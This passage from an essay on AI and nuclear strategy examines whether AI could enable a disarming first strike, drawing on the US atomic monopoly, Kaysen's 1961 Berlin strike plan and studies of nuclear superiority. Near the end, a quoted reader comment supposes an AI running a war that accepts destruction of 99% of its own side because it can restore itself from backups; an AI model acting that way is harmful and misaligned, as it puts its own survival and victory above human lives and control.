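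| Chance that the strike fails | Own deaths if it fails | Expected own deaths | Chance of enemy attack above which striking costs fewer own lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 million | 500,000 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 10 million | 2 million | 2% |
| 5% | 100 million | 5 million | 5% |
| 50% | 100 million | 50 million | 50% |

The third row allows for a shared failure, such as a single blind spot that leaves most of the rival's force intact.

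In a bad enough crisis, the chance of war can easily reach most of these thresholds. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Those odds would favour a strike in the first three rows of the table, yet Kennedy negotiated and both countries survived. The table leaves out negotiation, deaths in the rival country and the possibility that the attacker's 95% estimate is wrong.

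The leaders most likely to risk using a disarming capability are those who think war is coming anyway. Others might take the risk because they expect to lose power, or because they think permanent dominance is worth almost any sacrifice. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a democratic United States as unlikely to try unless it was almost certain of avoiding a catastrophic response. In a comment below the essay, the author adds that an authoritarian government would have fewer qualms.

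Fear of losing the AI race could also push leaders towards a strike. Winter-Levy thinks the fear of nuclear war would usually be stronger, because governments know what nuclear war looks like and are much less sure what living under a rival's AI dominance would mean. He also notes that American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20, while most academics regard either as a disaster that no gain could justify. A government that follows the American view could see some value in striking first without being certain that the strike would fully succeed.

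### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after the Second World War, no country could retaliate against the United States with nuclear weapons. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in 1946 and about 170 by the end of 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

In May 1949 a committee led by US Air Force general Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. But the committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and thought the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe.

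Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked attack, and did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. They had been willing to kill civilians on a huge scale in a war already under way. In one night in March 1945, American bombers burned nearly 17 square miles of Tokyo. Starting a war seems to have been harder for them, and the Harmon estimates suggest such a war would not have been quick. American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

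The United States gained little obvious bargaining power from its atomic monopoly. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The United States supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though these had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. Stalin did not shoot down the transport aircraft, and he lifted the blockade after 11 months. The monopoly did not prevent the blockade, though it may have discouraged him from going further.

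A country with a large AI lead could be in a stronger position than the United States was during its nuclear monopoly. It might have thousands of nuclear weapons, as well as conventional forces good enough to stop an invasion of its allies. The monopoly therefore shows that leaders may refrain from attacking a country without nuclear weapons, but not that they would also refrain when a quick victory looked likely.

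### Berlin, 1961

The 1961 Berlin crisis is a closer parallel to a disarming strike, because the Soviet Union by then had a small and vulnerable nuclear force. At a summit in June, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers until the end of the year to accept a new status for West Berlin. American plans to defend the city with conventional forces could easily have failed, and the next step was a nuclear war plan called SIOP-62.

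Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, considered that plan far too destructive. His *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) sketched a much smaller attack on the Soviet bombers and missiles that could reach the United States.

| | SIOP-62, full force | Kaysen's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Aim points | 1,077 | 88 |
| Attacking force | about 2,300 aircraft and missiles | 55 bombers in the first wave |
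| Soviet deaths | 54% of the population | under 1 million, perhaps 500,000 |
| American losses | at least 16 million casualties | from none to many millions of deaths |

Kaysen assumed that a quarter of the bombers would not get through, leaving 41. They would fly low to avoid radar and hit 62 bomber bases and missile sites within 15 minutes, with some attacking two targets each. Others would hit the remaining 26 bases about an hour later.

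He thought there was "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success". But he estimated that even a few megatons landing on American cities would kill 5 to 13 million people, because so many lived in New York and Chicago. The whole Soviet force carried 1,000 to 2,000 megatons. If the raid destroyed 99% of it, 10 to 20 megatons would be left, enough to kill that many people if they reached American cities.

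Kaysen also noted that the Soviets might have more missile sites than he assumed, that some bombers might be in the air, and that missile submarines might be at sea. The first wave would not hit the medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. Kaysen suggested either attacking them immediately afterwards or threatening Soviet cities to stop Moscow from using them.

American commanders disagreed about the size of the Soviet force. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, describes a meeting on 20 September at which General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers, doubted an intelligence estimate of only about 20 Soviet launch pads. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed. Kennedy asked how quickly the Soviets could fire their missiles. A week later Lemnitzer reported that crews on alert with fuelled missiles would need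 five to ten minutes, so some might have fired before the last of Kaysen's bombs fell. Crews on routine standby could have needed up to three hours.

Lemnitzer had already urged caution about such estimates in July. At a briefing on a study of a possible surprise attack in late 1963, he warned that its assumptions might be faulty, The American Prospect (1994) reports. The magazine interprets the study as a plan for an American first strike, but some historians think it concerned a Soviet attack.

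The strike never came close to happening. Kaysen had offered it as an alternative to SIOP-62 for use after a major defeat in Europe, not as a way to settle the crisis. In a television interview (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Carl Kaysen, 1986*), he said that he and his colleague Henry Rowen had never encouraged anyone to carry it out. Lemnitzer tacitly rejected it, and Kennedy was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons.

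*America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the senior Pentagon official Paul Nitze, describes a White House meeting on 10 October. Nitze said that if the United States was about to use nuclear weapons anyway, it should seriously consider a strategic first strike, after which it could "in some real sense be victorious". Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, replied that neither side could be sure of winning by striking first. The two men were considering the same forces but disagreed about how much uncertainty was acceptable.

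### What American superiority gained

Nitze was sure that American nuclear superiority had made Khrushchev drop his Berlin deadline on 17 October 1961. But *America's Cold Warrior* points out that the American advantage was much the same in 1958, when Khrushchev started the crisis, and in the summer of 1961, when he approved the building of the Berlin Wall. The advantage therefore cannot by itself explain why he gave way in October. Pentagon official Roswell Gilpatric's speech about the size of the American lead cannot explain it either, because he gave it four days after Khrushchev dropped the deadline.

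It is also hard to say who won. The Western powers kept West Berlin, while the wall stopped East Germans from leaving, which was what Khrushchev most urgently needed. Scholars who study crises statistically treat this one as a victory for the stronger side, but others doubt that anyone won.

This disagreement is part of an older debate about whether nuclear superiority is useful. Jervis argued in the 1980s that once both sides can destroy each other, having more or better weapons matters very little, because both would regret the war. *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence* (D'Ambruoso, 2023) makes a similar case about recent years. D'Ambruoso notes that the United States has not tried to disarm even North Korea, and thinks most leaders do not believe anyone can win a nuclear war.

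Lieber and Press reply in their 2020 book, *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, that nuclear powers have never behaved as if superiority were pointless, and have spent heavily for decades on ways to find and destroy each other's weapons. Lieber and Press argue that states can escape from a nuclear stalemate, so they compete to escape first and to stop their rivals from doing so. In a review of the book, also titled *The myth of the nuclear revolution* (2021), Craig and Amadae object that this confuses military planners with political leaders. The planners prepared to win a nuclear war, but when war seemed possible over Berlin and Cuba, the leaders made large concessions despite massive superiority. A long-lived policy can also be a mistake, such as America's 30-year refusal to recognise communist China.

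Both accounts could be right about AI, since Lieber and Press explain why a government would build a disarming capability and Craig and Amadae explain why its leaders might not use it. Jervis's argument depends on both countries being vulnerable, so it would no longer apply if AI could remove one country's vulnerability. It applies best to an attacker who is 90% or 95% confident of success, which is the level of confidence AI seems most likely to provide.

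Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist, thinks nuclear superiority helps in a crisis even without a disarming strike, because the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run a higher risk of one. If a leader values winning the dispute at *V* and would lose *L* in a war, the highest risk worth running is *V*/(*V* + *L*). If *V* is 1 and *L* is 99, that risk is 1%, and halving *L* raises it to about 2%. Jervis would answer that leaders do not calculate like this when they face the loss of either 20 cities or 40.

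In 2013, Kroenig published data on 20 crises between nuclear powers, and Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann published a study of 210 military threats meant to make an opponent give something up.

| Study | Comparison | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Kroenig | side with more nuclear weapons against side with fewer, in 26 pairings | 54% against 15% |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | threats by nuclear states against threats by other states | about 20% against about 32% |

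Kroenig's study measures who came out ahead in a crisis, which includes successfully defending what a country already has, while Sechser and Fuhrmann's measures whether a country could force another to change its behaviour. Nuclear weapons could help a country come out ahead in a crisis without helping it coerce another.

Neither dataset supports firm conclusions about AI. Kroenig's 26 pairings come from only 20 crises, so some crises count more than once, and the results depend on how he classifies cases like Berlin. Even in his data, the stronger side failed to win almost half the time. Nuclear states may also make more difficult demands than other states, which would lower their success rate in the other study. Hardly any of the cases in either dataset involved a country that knew it could disarm its opponent.

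### Giving in without a strike

If a rival's leaders were convinced that an attacker had a 95% chance of disarming them, they might well give in to moderate demands, even if they were wrong. A good bluff could work as well as a real capability, and nobody could easily expose it, because the strike cannot be tested.

But the rival would also know that the attacker had a 5% chance of losing several cities. It might reasonably doubt that anyone would run this risk over a trade agreement or a disputed island. To be convincing, the attacker might have to reveal how it had found the rival's weapons, and the rival could then move them. The rival might also refuse because giving in once could invite more demands.

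A rival's fear of a disarming strike could start the war that the attacker hoped to avoid. Press expects the resulting distrust to make escalation more likely in a crisis. The early 1960s offer some support. *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (2013) argues that American superiority and the deployment of American Jupiter missiles led Moscow to suspect that Washington was considering a first strike. In 1962 Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba. American superiority, which had helped to cause the crisis, may also have helped the United States during it. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, but the United States had to promise not to invade Cuba and secretly agree to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

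An attacker's own preparations can also make it harder to back down. Kaysen worried about what would happen if a false alarm sent American bombers towards the Soviet Union. Once recalled, the bombers would need about eight hours on the ground before they could fly again. Leaders might resist admitting that the alarm was false, because recalling the bombers would leave the country weaker in the middle of a crisis. An AI-planned strike might create a similar problem if the location of every launcher were known for only the next 20 minutes, because leaders who waited to check would lose the opportunity.

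### Whether automation would make losses easier to accept

A reader commenting on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that AI could make a country much less sensitive to nuclear retaliation, because the country could spread out its computers and restore any destroyed AI from backups. An AI in charge of the war might accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if the surviving 1% could rebuild and face no opponent.

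The essay's author agrees in part. Governments now need their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. If machines did all of this and leaders were safe in bunkers, leaders would find it easier to put their citizens at risk. He worries less about leaders deliberately starting a nuclear war to win it than about them taking more chances in disputes over resources.

A country would need far more than backups to recover, though. Today's AI depends on power stations, large data centres and a few very complex chip factories, all of which are hard to hide and slow to replace. Robots that could build all of these from raw materials might change that, but until then an automated economy could be easier to cripple than one that depends on people. Leaders also have families, as do the guards and officers whose loyalty they need.

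Indifference to losses also has a precedent. In 1957 Mao Zedong told a meeting of communist leaders in Moscow that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist. China then had a poor farming economy that depended almost entirely on human labour. Yet after it acquired nuclear weapons in 1964, Mao kept only a small force and promised never to use it first.
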